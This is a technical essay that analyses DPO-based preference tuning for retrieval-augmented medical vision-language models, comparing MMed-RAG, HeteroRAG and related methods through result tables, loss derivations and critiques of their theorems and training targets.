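| No | No | Yes | No | One interference pair |
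| Yes | No | Yes | No | Two interference pairs |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Two rescue pairs |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One rescue pair |
| No | No | No | No | None |

In the first row, the document corrects the model's mistake, but the model makes it again when the report is added. MMed-RAG would store no rescue or interference pair here, because the model is wrong both with all the retrieved text and with none of it. HeteroRAG also tests the model without the report and finds that the answer is then correct, so it can use this usage failure for training. In the fourth row, the report alone would have misled the model, but the document prevented this. Comparing the answers with all the retrieved text and with none would miss this too, because the model is right both times.

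The last row produces no pair, just as in MMed-RAG, because no combination of sources gives a right answer to contrast with the failure.

### What the extra comparisons teach

The three removals can produce duplicate pairs, because every interference pair for a given question has the same prompt, preferred answer and dispreferred answer. The two pairs in the second row are duplicates, so that question counts twice in training unless one of them is removed. Rescue pairs for the same yes/no question are also duplicates, because there is only one wrong answer to disprefer.

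The pairs also don't show which source caused the error. If a report misleads the model on one question and a document misleads it on another, both pairs train the model to prefer the true answer with both sources in the prompt. The model has to learn from many such pairs which kinds of text to rely on. Removing each source separately helps mainly by finding more questions to train on.

A written report counts as right if its average score against the reference exceeds a threshold, so small differences in score can create preference pairs. With a threshold of 40, a report scoring 41 would count as right and one scoring 39 as wrong, even if they described the same findings in slightly different words.

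### Image pairs and copied answers

Suppose the model, given the full prompt, answers "yes" to the question about the mass. The program then replaces the chest X-ray with the least similar radiology image, perhaps an ankle scan. If the model still answers "yes", training makes "yes" more probable with the chest X-ray and less probable with the ankle scan.

Using a clear replacement image instead of noise makes the training example more realistic, but the algorithm doesn't check that the replacement changes the correct answer. If the question is "is there a fracture?" and neither image shows one, "no" is correct for both, and training on the pair makes a correct answer less probable.

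The published examples show why copying is hard to detect when the answer is correct. In one, HeteroRAG writes a chest X-ray report that repeats two sentences from a retrieved report word for word. The first, about low lung volumes, also appears in the reference report, so the system scores well. In another, the system correctly describes the pattern of a lesion as "lobular". Chen and colleagues credit both retrieved sources, but the document only mentions "infiltrating lobular carcinoma" as a cause of disease and does not describe the pattern in this image. The model may have recognized the pattern, or it may have picked up a word that occurred twice in its prompt. Replacing the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

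A third example is more convincing. When asked what an MRI scan shows, the untuned model answers "calcified mass". HeteroRAG retrieves a passage on how fat appears in different types of MRI scan and correctly answers "fat-containing tumor". The passage helps only if the model connects it with the brightness of the lesion in the image.

### Results on Lingshu-7B

The paper has two versions with partly different results. The earlier version tests on eight sets of medical questions and trains on questions from all of them except Quilt-VQA. OMVQA-Rad and OMVQA-Oph are the radiology and ophthalmology parts of OmniMedVQA, a large collection of questions about medical images.

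| Dataset | Test questions | Lingshu-7B, no retrieval | HeteroRAG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMVQA-Rad | 1,200 | 74.92% | 82.08% | 7.2 |
| VQA-RAD | 272 | 72.79% | 80.51% | 7.7 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 416 | 83.65% | 86.78% | 3.1 |
| OMVQA-Oph | 1,200 | 80.83% | 91.25% | 10.4 |
| DME-VQA (ophthalmology) | 1,311 | 81.92% | 83.68% | 1.8 |
| Quilt-VQA (pathology) | 343 | 49.27% | 69.97% | 20.7 |
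| PathMMU (pathology) | 598 | 57.36% | 75.08% | 17.7 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 3,391 | 77.38% | 91.45% | 14.1 |

HeteroRAG improved on the untuned model on every benchmark, with the largest gains in pathology. MMed-RAG, which Chen and colleagues reran on the same model, did better than HeteroRAG on SLAKE and DME-VQA.

The later version treats OMVQA-Rad and OMVQA-Oph as outside the training data, along with Quilt-VQA. HeteroRAG scores 80.42%, 86.00% and 72.89% on the three, respectively. Its gain on OMVQA-Oph fell from 10.4 points to 5.2, which suggests that training on similar questions produced much of the earlier gain. But the two versions differ in other details, which may also have affected the result. The later results avoid one weakness of the RULE and MMed-RAG evaluations, which mostly tested models on the datasets that supplied their training questions.

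Report writing also improved. The table below includes the untuned model with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each decoding step instead of one. RaTEScore compares the medical terms in a generated report with those in the reference, so it measures content more closely than ROUGE-L does.

| Dataset and measure | Lingshu-7B | Lingshu-7B with beam search | HeteroRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
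| MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L | 30.39 | 30.04 | 39.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, RaTEScore | 53.30 | 50.02 | 60.73 |
| IU-Xray, ROUGE-L | 41.00 | 42.77 | 46.18 |
| IU-Xray, RaTEScore | 57.95 | 65.31 | 65.92 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed, ROUGE-L | 14.30 | 11.68 | 24.62 |

On IU-Xray, beam search alone, without retrieval or training, raised RaTEScore by 7.4 points, compared with 8.0 for HeteroRAG. On MIMIC-CXR, beam search lowered the score by 3.3 points, while HeteroRAG raised it by 7.4. The MIMIC-CXR gain is therefore better evidence for HeteroRAG than the IU-Xray gain.

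### Switching retrieval off

Chen and colleagues also ran two controls that RULE and MMed-RAG lack. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Lingshu-7B on the original questions without retrieved text, and they tested the preference-tuned model with retrieval turned off.

| Setting | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no retrieval | 74.92% | 80.83% | 49.27% |
| Supervised, no retrieval | 75.00% | 82.17% | 63.85% |
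| Preference-tuned, no retrieval | 74.33% | 80.58% | 49.85% |
| Preference-tuned, reports only | 74.17% | 79.08% | 53.94% |
| Preference-tuned, documents only | 75.08% | 81.33% | 62.97% |
| Preference-tuned, reports and documents | 80.42% | 86.00% | 72.89% |

Tuning barely changed the model's accuracy without retrieval, so it had not made the model noticeably better at answering from the image and its own knowledge. With retrieval, the tuned model answered 73 more questions correctly on OMVQA-Rad, 65 more on OMVQA-Oph and 79 more on Quilt-VQA. Tuning had therefore not taught the model to ignore retrieved text, the main worry about RULE's one-sided pairs.

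These counts also give the minimum number of errors that retrieval corrected. On Quilt-VQA, the tuned model made 172 errors without retrieval, so a net gain of 79 correct answers means that retrieval corrected at least 46% of them. The minimum is 24% on OMVQA-Rad and 28% on OMVQA-Oph. The true shares are higher if retrieval also made some correct answers wrong.

Switching retrieval off could hide some of what the model learned, because every preference pair had reports and documents in its prompt. The model might have learned something general, such as how often the answer is "yes", but apply it only when the prompt contains retrieved text. Giving the tuned model irrelevant reports and documents would test this, because the prompt would keep its usual form but lose its useful content.

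This possibility matters most for Quilt-VQA. Supervised training without retrieval raised the score there by 14.6 points, so much of the untuned model's weakness did not come from missing evidence. Lingshu-7B also started unusually low, since two other medical models of similar size each scored 66.18% without HeteroRAG. HeteroRAG beats the supervised model by 9.0 points on Quilt-VQA, compared with 23.6 over the untuned model. It beats the supervised model by 5.4 points on OMVQA-Rad and 3.8 on OMVQA-Oph.

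### Failure rates by kind of pair

Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised model on the same reports and documents. They compared it with the original and preference-tuned models on accuracy and three failure rates: MD for image neglect, KUD for usage failures and KID for interference. They averaged each result over the same three datasets. Preference tuning gave the highest accuracy and substantially reduced all three failure rates.

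The supervised model also trained with retrieved text, so practice at reading such prompts can't by itself explain preference tuning's advantage. The choice of training questions might still explain it, because supervised training used the whole training set, while preference tuning used only questions on which the model's behaviour met one of the algorithm's conditions. Supervised training on only the preferred answers to those questions would show how much the dispreferred answers contribute.

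Chen and colleagues then varied which kinds of preference pair they included in training. Each kind improved accuracy and lowered both the overall failure rates and the specific rate it was designed to lower. HeteroRAG's separate failure rates indicate that rescue and interference pairs correct different failures, which MMed-RAG's experiments had not settled.

Training a model against one failure can make another worse. Lee and colleagues found that pairs aimed only at misleading images could strengthen a model's bias towards text, and suggested that the training objective may have to address bias in both directions. HeteroRAG does this for retrieved text by including both rescue and interference pairs.

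### Reports and documents together

Oddly, the controls also show that combining reports and documents raised the tuned model's accuracy on every dataset by about six points more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with no retrieval, reports alone changed accuracy by −0.2 points on OMVQA-Rad and −1.5 on OMVQA-Oph, and documents alone added less than a point on each, but both together added 6.1 and 5.4 points. On Quilt-VQA, reports added 4.1 points, documents 13.1, and both 23.0.

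The sources may complement each other, since a document can explain what a finding looks like and a report can show how a radiologist described a similar image. But if the researchers removed each source only at test time, the result could also reflect the model's training, because the model always had both sources during tuning and may handle either one poorly by itself. In the paper's earlier version, a model that used MMed-RAG's training with reports alone reached 79.50% on OMVQA-Rad, 4.6 points above the untuned model. The tuned model had trained on OMVQA questions, but its result still suggests that reports can be useful by themselves to a model trained with only reports.

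Removing only the textbooks lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on OMVQA-Rad, 5.1 on OMVQA-Oph and 5.8 on Quilt-VQA. Removing only the research articles, by far the largest collection, lowered it by just 1.0, 1.7 and 4.1 points. On OMVQA-Rad, the losses from removing each of the five collections separately add up to 11.9 points, but removing all the documents at once lowered accuracy by only 6.3, so the separate losses don't measure each collection's share of the gain.

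### Better search or better tuning

The search accounts for much of HeteroRAG's results. Chen and colleagues replaced the query writer with a simpler search that compares the image and question directly with the documents. They also tested the query writer without each of its two training stages.

| Document search | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 75.67% | 83.92% | 66.76% |
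| Query writer, DPO only | 75.67% | 82.17% | 65.89% |
| Query writer, supervised only | 78.33% | 83.92% | 69.10% |
| Query writer, supervised then DPO | 80.42% | 86.00% | 72.89% |

With the simpler search, the system lost 4.8 points of its 5.5-point gain over the untuned model on OMVQA-Rad. It lost a smaller share of its gain on OMVQA-Oph (2.1 of 5.2 points) and Quilt-VQA (6.1 of 23.6). Preference tuning of the answers therefore helps much less when the documents are poor, at least on the radiology questions.

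In the table, training the query writer with DPO after supervised training added between 2.1 and 3.8 points. Without supervised training, DPO did no better than the simpler search on OMVQA-Rad and worse on the other two datasets. The model probably needs to write reasonable queries before it can benefit from learning which ones are better.

HeteroRAG's gain is hard to divide into a part from search and a part from tuning. Separating them would take four results for each dataset, with the untuned and tuned models each tested with the simpler and the better search. Even then, the two would interact, because the search determines what is in the prompt when the program looks for preference pairs. A better search therefore changes the training data as well as the test. For example, if it finds more useful documents, it will tend to produce more rescue pairs.

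### Adding the retrieved images

Each retrieved report comes with the image it describes, and Chen and colleagues tried including those images when they built the pairs and trained the model. In the earlier version of the paper, this lowered accuracy from 82.08% to 80.08% on OMVQA-Rad and from 91.25% to 89.50% on OMVQA-Oph, but raised it from 69.97% to 72.59% on Quilt-VQA. The unweighted average across the three datasets fell by 0.4 points, and the system answered 36 fewer of the 2,743 questions correctly.

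MMed-RAG lost accuracy on all three datasets when given the images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the images repeat information already in the reports and make it harder for the model to combine its sources. The model may also confuse a retrieved image with the one in the question. The gain on Quilt-VQA is nine questions, too few to show that pathology is different.

### The errors that remain

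Lingshu-32B's labels for the system's errors, whose averages appeared earlier, look different when converted to numbers of questions.

| | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 235 | 168 | 93 |
| Retrieved text lacked the evidence | 46 | 39 | 41 |
| Text and image were both sufficient | 178 | 118 | 41 |
| Other causes | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If perfect retrieval corrected every error in the second row, accuracy on OMVQA-Rad would rise from 80.4% to 84.3%. Correcting every error in the third row instead would raise it to 95.3%. On Quilt-VQA, either improvement would raise accuracy from 72.9% to 84.8%. So the best target for further work depends on the field, and better retrieval could still improve accuracy in pathology substantially.

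Chen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from retrieval to reasoning, and that models with about 7 billion parameters still struggle to resolve subtle conflicts between sources. The counts support the claim that most remaining radiology and ophthalmology errors occur despite adequate evidence, but showing that the bottleneck moved would require the same analysis with an older retriever. Lingshu-32B also had the correct answer when it judged the evidence, which could have led it to rate insufficient passages as sufficient.

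The third row also combines cases where the model didn't use the evidence with cases where something in the prompt misled it. Researchers could separate them by having the tuned model answer those 337 questions again without retrieval. The ones it then got right would be interference failures, and the rest would be usage failures.

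## What the training loss rewards and what the proofs show

Rescue pairs are meant to teach the model to use helpful text, and interference pairs are meant to teach it to resist misleading text. The DPO loss has no separate term for either goal. It measures only how far training has moved the probabilities of two answers, each under a particular prompt. What the model learns from a pair therefore depends on the prompt used in the loss, which may differ from the prompt that produced the answer.

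### Two aims, one comparison

Chen and colleagues score both answers in a rescue or interference pair under the full prompt. On a yes/no question, both kinds of pair therefore express the same preference for the right answer over the wrong one, given that prompt. They differ only in which questions the program selected.

Under the full prompt, the model already gives the right answer in a rescue pair, which training reinforces, but gives the wrong answer in an interference pair, which training has to correct.

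The loss takes no account of this difference. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of p and the wrong one 1 − p, and the reference model gives the right answer $p_0$. The margin inside the DPO loss is then

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The loss depends only on how far training has moved the log-odds of the right answer, not on whether that answer is now the more probable one. In each of the three cases in the table below, training raises the log-odds by 2, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598.

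| Pair | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 80% | 96.7% |
| Interference, model mildly misled | 30% | 76.0% |
| Interference, model badly misled | 5% | 28.0% |

The model still gets the last question wrong, but the loss has improved as much as for the others. Supervised fine-tuning would initially push hardest on that question, because the slope of its loss with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p in size, which is 0.95 for that question and 0.2 for the rescue pair. The slope of the DPO loss starts at 0.05 for all three.

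If the loss treats the two kinds of pair alike, anything the model learns about when to trust the text must come from the mixture of questions. In a very simple model where the image and the text favor opposite answers in every pair, the text is right in the rescue pairs and the image is right in the interference pairs. Giving the text more weight in every pair then lowers the loss on rescue pairs and raises it on interference pairs. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is lowest when the relative weight of text and image stays unchanged. The model can improve only by learning something else, such as how to tell whether a report fits the image, or the answers to the training questions.

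When the numbers of rescue and interference pairs differ, a general change in trust lowers the loss. For radiology, MMed-RAG used 1,989 rescue pairs and 1,235 interference pairs, a modest imbalance that favors a general bias towards the text. In the simple model, with β at 0.1 and the reports in every prompt, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of following the text by $(1989/1235)^{1/\beta}$, or about 117. The average loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.666, so a short training run would probably produce a much smaller change.

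### If the prompt leaves out the reports

The published description of MMed-RAG is inconsistent about the prompt. Its algorithm stores only the image and the question with each rescue or interference pair, but its theoretical section defines the prompt as the image, the question and the retrieved text. The two readings give the pairs opposite roles.

| Pair | Reports in the prompt | Reports left out |
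|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Reinforces a right answer that the reports helped produce | Corrects an error the model makes without help |
| Interference | Corrects an error that the reports caused | Reinforces a right answer the model gives without help |

If the reports were left out, neither kind of pair would give the model practice at judging them. Rescue pairs would work like ordinary training on questions the model had missed. Interference pairs would make the model more confident in answers it already got right, so a misleading report might be less likely to change them. Interference could therefore still fall, but for a different reason than the paper gives.

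The theoretical section also describes a third arrangement, in which the preferred and dispreferred answers come from different prompts, one with the reports and one without. But the accompanying loss scores both answers under the same prompt.

Xia and colleagues have released their code, which should show how they ran the experiments. A large rise in MMed-RAG's accuracy without retrieval after tuning would suggest that its training prompts left out the reports. HeteroRAG's accuracy without retrieval barely changed after tuning, as expected if every training prompt contained retrieved text.

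### The same answer under two images

Image pairs depart further from ordinary DPO, because they compare one answer under two images. If v is the real image, v* the irrelevant one and y the shared answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid v)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v^*)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid v^*)}\right]\right)$$

with the question and the retrieved text the same on both sides. One of MMed-RAG's equations prints the same prompt in both terms. Taken literally, the terms would cancel, the loss would stay at 0.693 and the model would learn nothing. This is presumably a slip in the notation, since the main loss and the proofs use separate images.

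The more serious problem concerns Z(x), the normalizing term in DPO's derivation, which cancels only when both answers share a prompt. Under two different images, the difference in reward is

$$r(v,y) - r(v^*,y) = \beta\left[\rho(y\mid v) - \rho(y\mid v^*)\right] + \beta\log\frac{Z(v)}{Z(v^*)}$$

where ρ is the log-ratio as before. The last term disappears only if Z happens to be equal for the two images. The image loss simply omits it.

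For example, suppose the question is "is there a mass?", the retrieved report supports "yes", and the irrelevant image is an ankle scan. On the chest X-ray, "yes" gets a reward of 1 and "no" gets 0. On the ankle scan, suppose neither answer is better, so both get 0. With β set to 1 for easy arithmetic, DPO's formula gives the model that best balances reward against drift.

| | Chest X-ray | Ankle scan |
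|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability of "yes" | 80% | 70% |
| Z | 2.37 | 1 |
| Best model's probability of "yes" | 91.6% | 70% |
| Log-ratio of "yes" | 0.135 | 0 |

The true difference in reward is 1, but the difference in log-ratios is only 0.135. The gap of 0.865 is the logarithm of 2.37. The image loss therefore keeps changing a model that is already optimal by DPO's standard.

Most of that push affects the ankle scan. Raising the probability of "yes" from 80% to 100% on the chest X-ray would add at most 0.223 to the log-ratio. To reach a difference of 1, the model must also lower the probability of "yes" on the ankle scan from 70% to 32% or less, although neither answer earns a reward there. With β at its usual 0.1, even a modest margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 5, so the probability of "yes" on the ankle scan must fall below 1%.

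The image loss is thus a heuristic extension of DPO that the derivation of DPO doesn't justify. It may still be useful, but the justification has to come from the experiments in MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG, which both reported less image neglect after training.

It is also unclear how the model should answer for the ankle scan. If the question means "does this image show a mass?", the answer depends on the ankle, and the chest report is irrelevant. If it means "does this patient have a mass?", the report may be the best evidence. A radiologist would point out that the image and the report don't match. The later version of HeteroRAG's algorithm stores an image pair only if the model gave a different answer to the ankle scan without the retrieved text, but this doesn't determine the correct answer for that scan.

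Developers could keep the ankle scan in the prompt for both answers, with "this image does not show the chest" as the preferred answer and "yes" as the dispreferred one. Because both answers would share a prompt, the normalizing term would cancel, and the model would learn what to say as well as what to avoid.

### MMed-RAG's theorems

Xia and colleagues prove two theorems about how preference tuning changes a model's dependence on its inputs. They define the weight of the image as

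$$\text{wt}(x_v,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_v}\log \pi(y\mid x)\right)^{2}\right]$$

The weight of the image is the squared sensitivity of an answer's log-probability to a tiny change in the image, averaged over the answers the model would give. The weight of the retrieved text has the same form. For a linear model, $y = \theta_1 x_v + \theta_2 x_t + \text{noise}$, the weight of the image is $\theta_1^2$.

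Theorem 4.1 covers image pairs. If the untuned model's weight on the image is below a threshold, training on the image loss increases it. The threshold depends on how strongly the balance between preferred and dispreferred answers varies with the image. Xia and colleagues note that a model that ignores the image could meet this condition, but they don't report the weight or the threshold for LLaVA-Med-1.5.

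Theorem 4.2 covers rescue and interference pairs together. It assumes that helpful text starts with a weight below one threshold and misleading text with a weight above another. Training then raises the weight of the helpful text and lowers that of the misleading text. The paper also assumes a limit on how fast the model's answer can change as the text changes, so a report that flips the answer must differ by some minimum amount from one that doesn't. The limit has to be loose for medical reports, because deleting the word "no" can reverse a finding.

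Both proofs assume that the model has enough parameters to reach the exact minimum of the loss. That minimum has a simple form:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q_w(y\mid x)}{q_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred answers. An answer becomes more probable if it is more common among preferred answers than dispreferred ones, and a small β magnifies the difference. The factor of 117 in the radiology example comes from the same kind of expression.

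For image pairs, the proof treats the image and the answer as a joint outcome, given the question and the reports. Both sides of a pair share the question and the reports, so the normalizing term cancels. But a vision-language model assigns probabilities to answers given an image, not to images. The proof replaces the joint probability with the probability of the answer given the image, without specifying when the two are interchangeable. They give the same log-ratio only if training leaves the distribution of images unchanged, and training may then be unable to reach the minimum above. The formula also compares how often an answer is preferred and dispreferred for the same image, but in these pairs clear X-rays appear only on the preferred side and noised images only on the dispreferred side.

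### What the theorems leave open

A larger weight does not mean a more accurate model. The paper's own linear example makes this easy to see. Suppose the preferred answers follow the image with a slope of $b_w$, the dispreferred answers follow it with a slope of $b_l$, and the untuned model has a slope of $\theta_0$. The tuned slope is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{b_w - b_l}{\beta}$$

If the preferred slope is 1, the dispreferred slope is 0.1, the untuned slope is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the tuned slope is 2.0. Tuning increases the image's weight a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4. But the model's slope goes from 0.8 below the preferred slope to 1.0 above it, so the model becomes slightly less accurate. The loss rewards the contrast between the two sets of answers, so training doesn't stop when the model matches the preferred set.

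On yes/no questions, the image weight also depends on confidence. The weight is $s^2p(1-p)$, where $s$ is the rate at which the log-odds change with the image and $p$ is the probability of "yes". When $s$ is 2, the weight is 1.0 for a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, but only about 0.04 for one that gives either answer a probability of 99%. A model that reads an X-ray clearly and answers with confidence can therefore have a lower image weight than a less confident model.

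The same formula applies to misleading text, which is a problem for Theorem 4.2. Suppose a report leads the model to give the wrong answer a probability of 80%, and tuning reduces this to 30%. If s stays the same, $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.16 to 0.21, so the report's weight increases even though the model no longer follows it.

The theorem's assumption about misleading text fails in this example. It requires the threshold to be smaller than the starting weight, but the threshold is at least 2.9 times the starting weight. The starting weight is the untuned model's squared sensitivity to the report, averaged over the untuned model's answers. The threshold is at least as large as the same squared sensitivity averaged over the tuned model's answers. The assumption can therefore hold only if tuning moves probability towards the less sensitive answers. But on a yes/no question, the less probable answer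 is always the more sensitive one, because a change of one percentage point is a twentieth of 20% and only an eightieth of 80%. When a report misleads the model, the less probable answer is the right one, so tuning is meant to move probability towards the more sensitive answer.

Tuning can still reduce interference in such cases, as the experiments suggest it did. The theorem just doesn't explain why.

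The theorems also don't cover finite training sets. They describe the exact minimum for known distributions of answers, whereas MMed-RAG trained a low-rank update on about 10,000 question-answering pairs. A model could fit those pairs by memorizing answers and learn little that applies to new questions.

Finally, the theorems don't show that a model can recognize misleading text when it answers a new question. In the theorems, text counts as helpful if it leads to the true answer and misleading if it leads to a false one. The training program can sort text this way because it has the correct answers, but in use the model would have to judge from the image and the text alone. The theorems don't identify any cues it could use to do this.

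### Preference tuning that overlooks the image

Even when the prompt includes the image and the context, a model can often lower the DPO loss without using them. If the preferred answers are generally more cautious or better written, the model can learn to favor that style regardless of what the image shows.

To test whether a model neglects images after ordinary preference tuning, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, added severe noise to the images. On a sample of 100 images, performance differed by only 9% between the original and noisy versions. They conclude that the model had mostly memorized preferences about text. The sample is small, though, and without the same comparison for the untuned model, it's hard to tell whether tuning caused the neglect or failed to correct it.

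Developers had already tried to fix the problem with mDPO, a 2024 method that adds a comparison between images to the loss. Jiang and colleagues do the same but choose the dispreferred image more carefully. Their program picks out the key words in the preferred answer, finds the matching regions of the image with a segmentation model, and adds noise only to those regions. The image loss compares the preferred answer under the original and altered images, so it is missing the same normalizing term as the medical methods.

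The next table shows the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image, measured on Object HalBench. All the tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B used the same preference data.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| mDPO | 29.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method, without the image loss | 21.9% |
| With noise over the whole image | 21.7% |
| With noise on a random 20% of the image | 16.5% |
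| With noise on the key regions | 13.4% |

Adding noise to the whole image worked hardly better than using no image loss at all. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to spot such crude changes within a few steps, after which the text preferences dominate. This matters for MMed-RAG because its irrelevant images are almost entirely noise. HeteroRAG avoids that problem by using clear replacement images, but these may also be easy to tell apart from the originals because the program picks the least similar image available. Altering only the part of an X-ray that contains the finding would make the two images harder to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues' results come from descriptions of ordinary photos, though, and may not carry over to medical questions with retrieved text.

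The table also shows that the image loss explains only part of the improvement. Without it, the method still did better than mDPO, which has an image comparison. The method's other parts include an easy-to-hard training order and an extra loss that discourages drops in the preferred answer's reward.

That extra loss addresses another weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1 and −6, but in the second case the preferred answer is only 37% as probable as under the reference model. When Jiang and colleagues left out the extra loss, the rewards of both answers fell together, and the share of descriptions with invented objects rose from 13.4% to 16.9%. Yes/no questions offer some protection because probability taken from one answer will mostly go to the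 other, whereas in a long report it can go to many other wordings.

Long reports have further problems. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that DPO scores a medical answer as a whole, so it gives clinically critical words no more weight than filler. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of 60 routine words in the preferred report by 0.05 but lowers that of the one word that decides the diagnosis by 1. The report's log-ratio still rises by 2, which by itself lowers the loss. They also warn that using fixed reference texts as preferred answers can teach style instead of clinical correctness. This applies to MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG in report writing, where their training pairs favor the reference report over one the model wrote. Neither problem is likely to arise much on yes/no questions.

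### Measuring the effect of added context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ask the same question about text in the prompt. Their prompts contain an image, a question and a helpful caption. They measure the DPO margin, $m = \beta[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$, with the caption and again without it. The difference is the Contextual Preference Gain:

$$\text{CPG} = m(\text{with caption}) - m(\text{without caption})$$

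For DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO, the gains clustered near zero. Models with higher gains tended to invent fewer objects. Ko and colleagues call the existing methods "context-blind".

A model can have zero gain and still use captions well, because DPO's margins are relative to the reference model. Suppose that the caption raised the log-odds of the right answer from 0 to 2 before tuning, and raises them from 3 to 5 after tuning. The gain is zero, but the caption still multiplies the odds by 7.4. Near-zero gain therefore means that DPO didn't teach the model to use captions more than it did before tuning. This caveat doesn't apply to SimPO if its gain was computed from SimPO's own reward, which has no reference model.

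To correct the problem, Ko and colleagues add two terms to the loss in a method called C²-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\text{with}) + \lambda_c\left[-\log\sigma(\text{CPG})\right] + \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\text{without})$$

The second term rewards a stronger preference when the caption is present. The third keeps the model preferring the right answer when the caption is absent.

This comparison across prompts fits DPO's derivation, unlike the image loss in MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG. Each margin compares two answers to one prompt, so the normalizing term cancels within that margin. For the chest X-ray and the ankle scan, the same calculation would compare "yes" with "no" under each image. The ideal model's margins would be 1 and 0, and their difference would be 1, the true value that the image loss did not give.

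The next table gives the share of descriptions that mention invented objects. The first tuned version was trained without captions, the second with captions and ordinary DPO, and the third with C²-DPO.

| Model | Untuned | DPO, no captions | DPO with captions | C²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16.1% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came before the new loss was applied. Adding captions to the training prompts cut LLaVA's rate by more than 20 points, even though ordinary DPO supposedly fails to use them. C²-DPO then lowered the rate by about one more point for each model, which for Qwen2-VL-2B is the 36% relative reduction that the paper highlights. The paper also reports a 60% reduction in the share of individual object mentions that are invented, but its figures show a drop from 1.6% to 1.0%, which is a 38% reduction.

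The two extra terms worked only in combination. Adding the CPG term alone left LLaVA's rate at 5.9% and raised Qwen2-VL-2B's from 2.5% to 3.5%. Ko and colleagues include the third term because a model can widen the gap by weakening its preference without the caption. A model can similarly reduce the image loss by lowering an answer's probability under the irrelevant image, and neither MMed-RAG nor HeteroRAG includes a term to prevent this.

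C²-DPO would need a further change to work with retrieval, because it assumes that the added context is helpful. A misleading report is evidence against the right answer, so it makes little sense to reward the model for preferring that answer more strongly with the report than without it. A more reasonable target is for the model to still prefer the right answer when the report is present. Developers could apply the CPG term to rescue pairs and only ordinary DPO, with and without the report, to interference pairs.

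Ko and colleagues tested imperfect captions by randomly masking them during training. With a masking probability of 50%, Qwen2-VL-2B's rate rose to 13.0% with ordinary DPO and 8.4% with C²-DPO. A report from the wrong patient would be a different and probably harder test, because it adds false information, while masking only removes information.

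## Training targets for evidence that contradicts the model

To build a preference pair, developers must decide which answer is better. They have used two targets for cases where retrieved text contradicts the model's own answer. Under the truth target, the better answer is the true one, whether it comes from the text, the image or the model's weights. RULE, MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG all use this target. Under the passage target, the better answer is the one in any retrieved passage that addresses the question, even if it is false. Under this target, the model should use the knowledge in its weights only when the passages are irrelevant.

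### One question, two preferred answers

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a text-only test called ConFiQA by inserting false facts into passages about well-known subjects. One question asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. Moore was English, so the true answer is Charles III. But the passage describes Moore as American and names Željko Komšić, in reality a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. Bi and colleagues trained the model to prefer the passage's answer, "Željko Komšić", to "Charles III".

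The truth target would reverse this pair and flip the sign of the margin in the DPO loss, so any training step that lowers the loss under one target raises it under the other. For example, a model with a margin of 0.5 in favor of Komšić has a loss of 0.474 under the passage target and 0.974 under the truth target.

| Retrieved passage | Truth target | Passage target |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | The true answer | The true answer |
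| Gives a false answer | The true answer | The false answer |
| Doesn't answer the question | The true answer | The model's own answer, right or wrong |

The argument for the truth target is accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that told users in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce, faithfully reproducing a joke it had retrieved from a forum thread. The passage target also suits radiology poorly, because the retrieved reports describe other patients.

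The passage target is easier to justify when facts change. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US election, while a retrieved news passage reports that Biden has left the race and Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee. If the news came after the model's training, the model can't check it against its weights, and its confidence in "Biden" is misleading. With the passage target, whoever maintains the document collection can update the model's answers by updating the documents. The target also makes training data easier to build, because a program can create preference pairs without knowing which answer is true.

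Some newer systems still favor retrieved text. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without retrieval and follows the retrieved evidence when the two answers disagree. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) aims to stop stored knowledge from overriding retrieved evidence.

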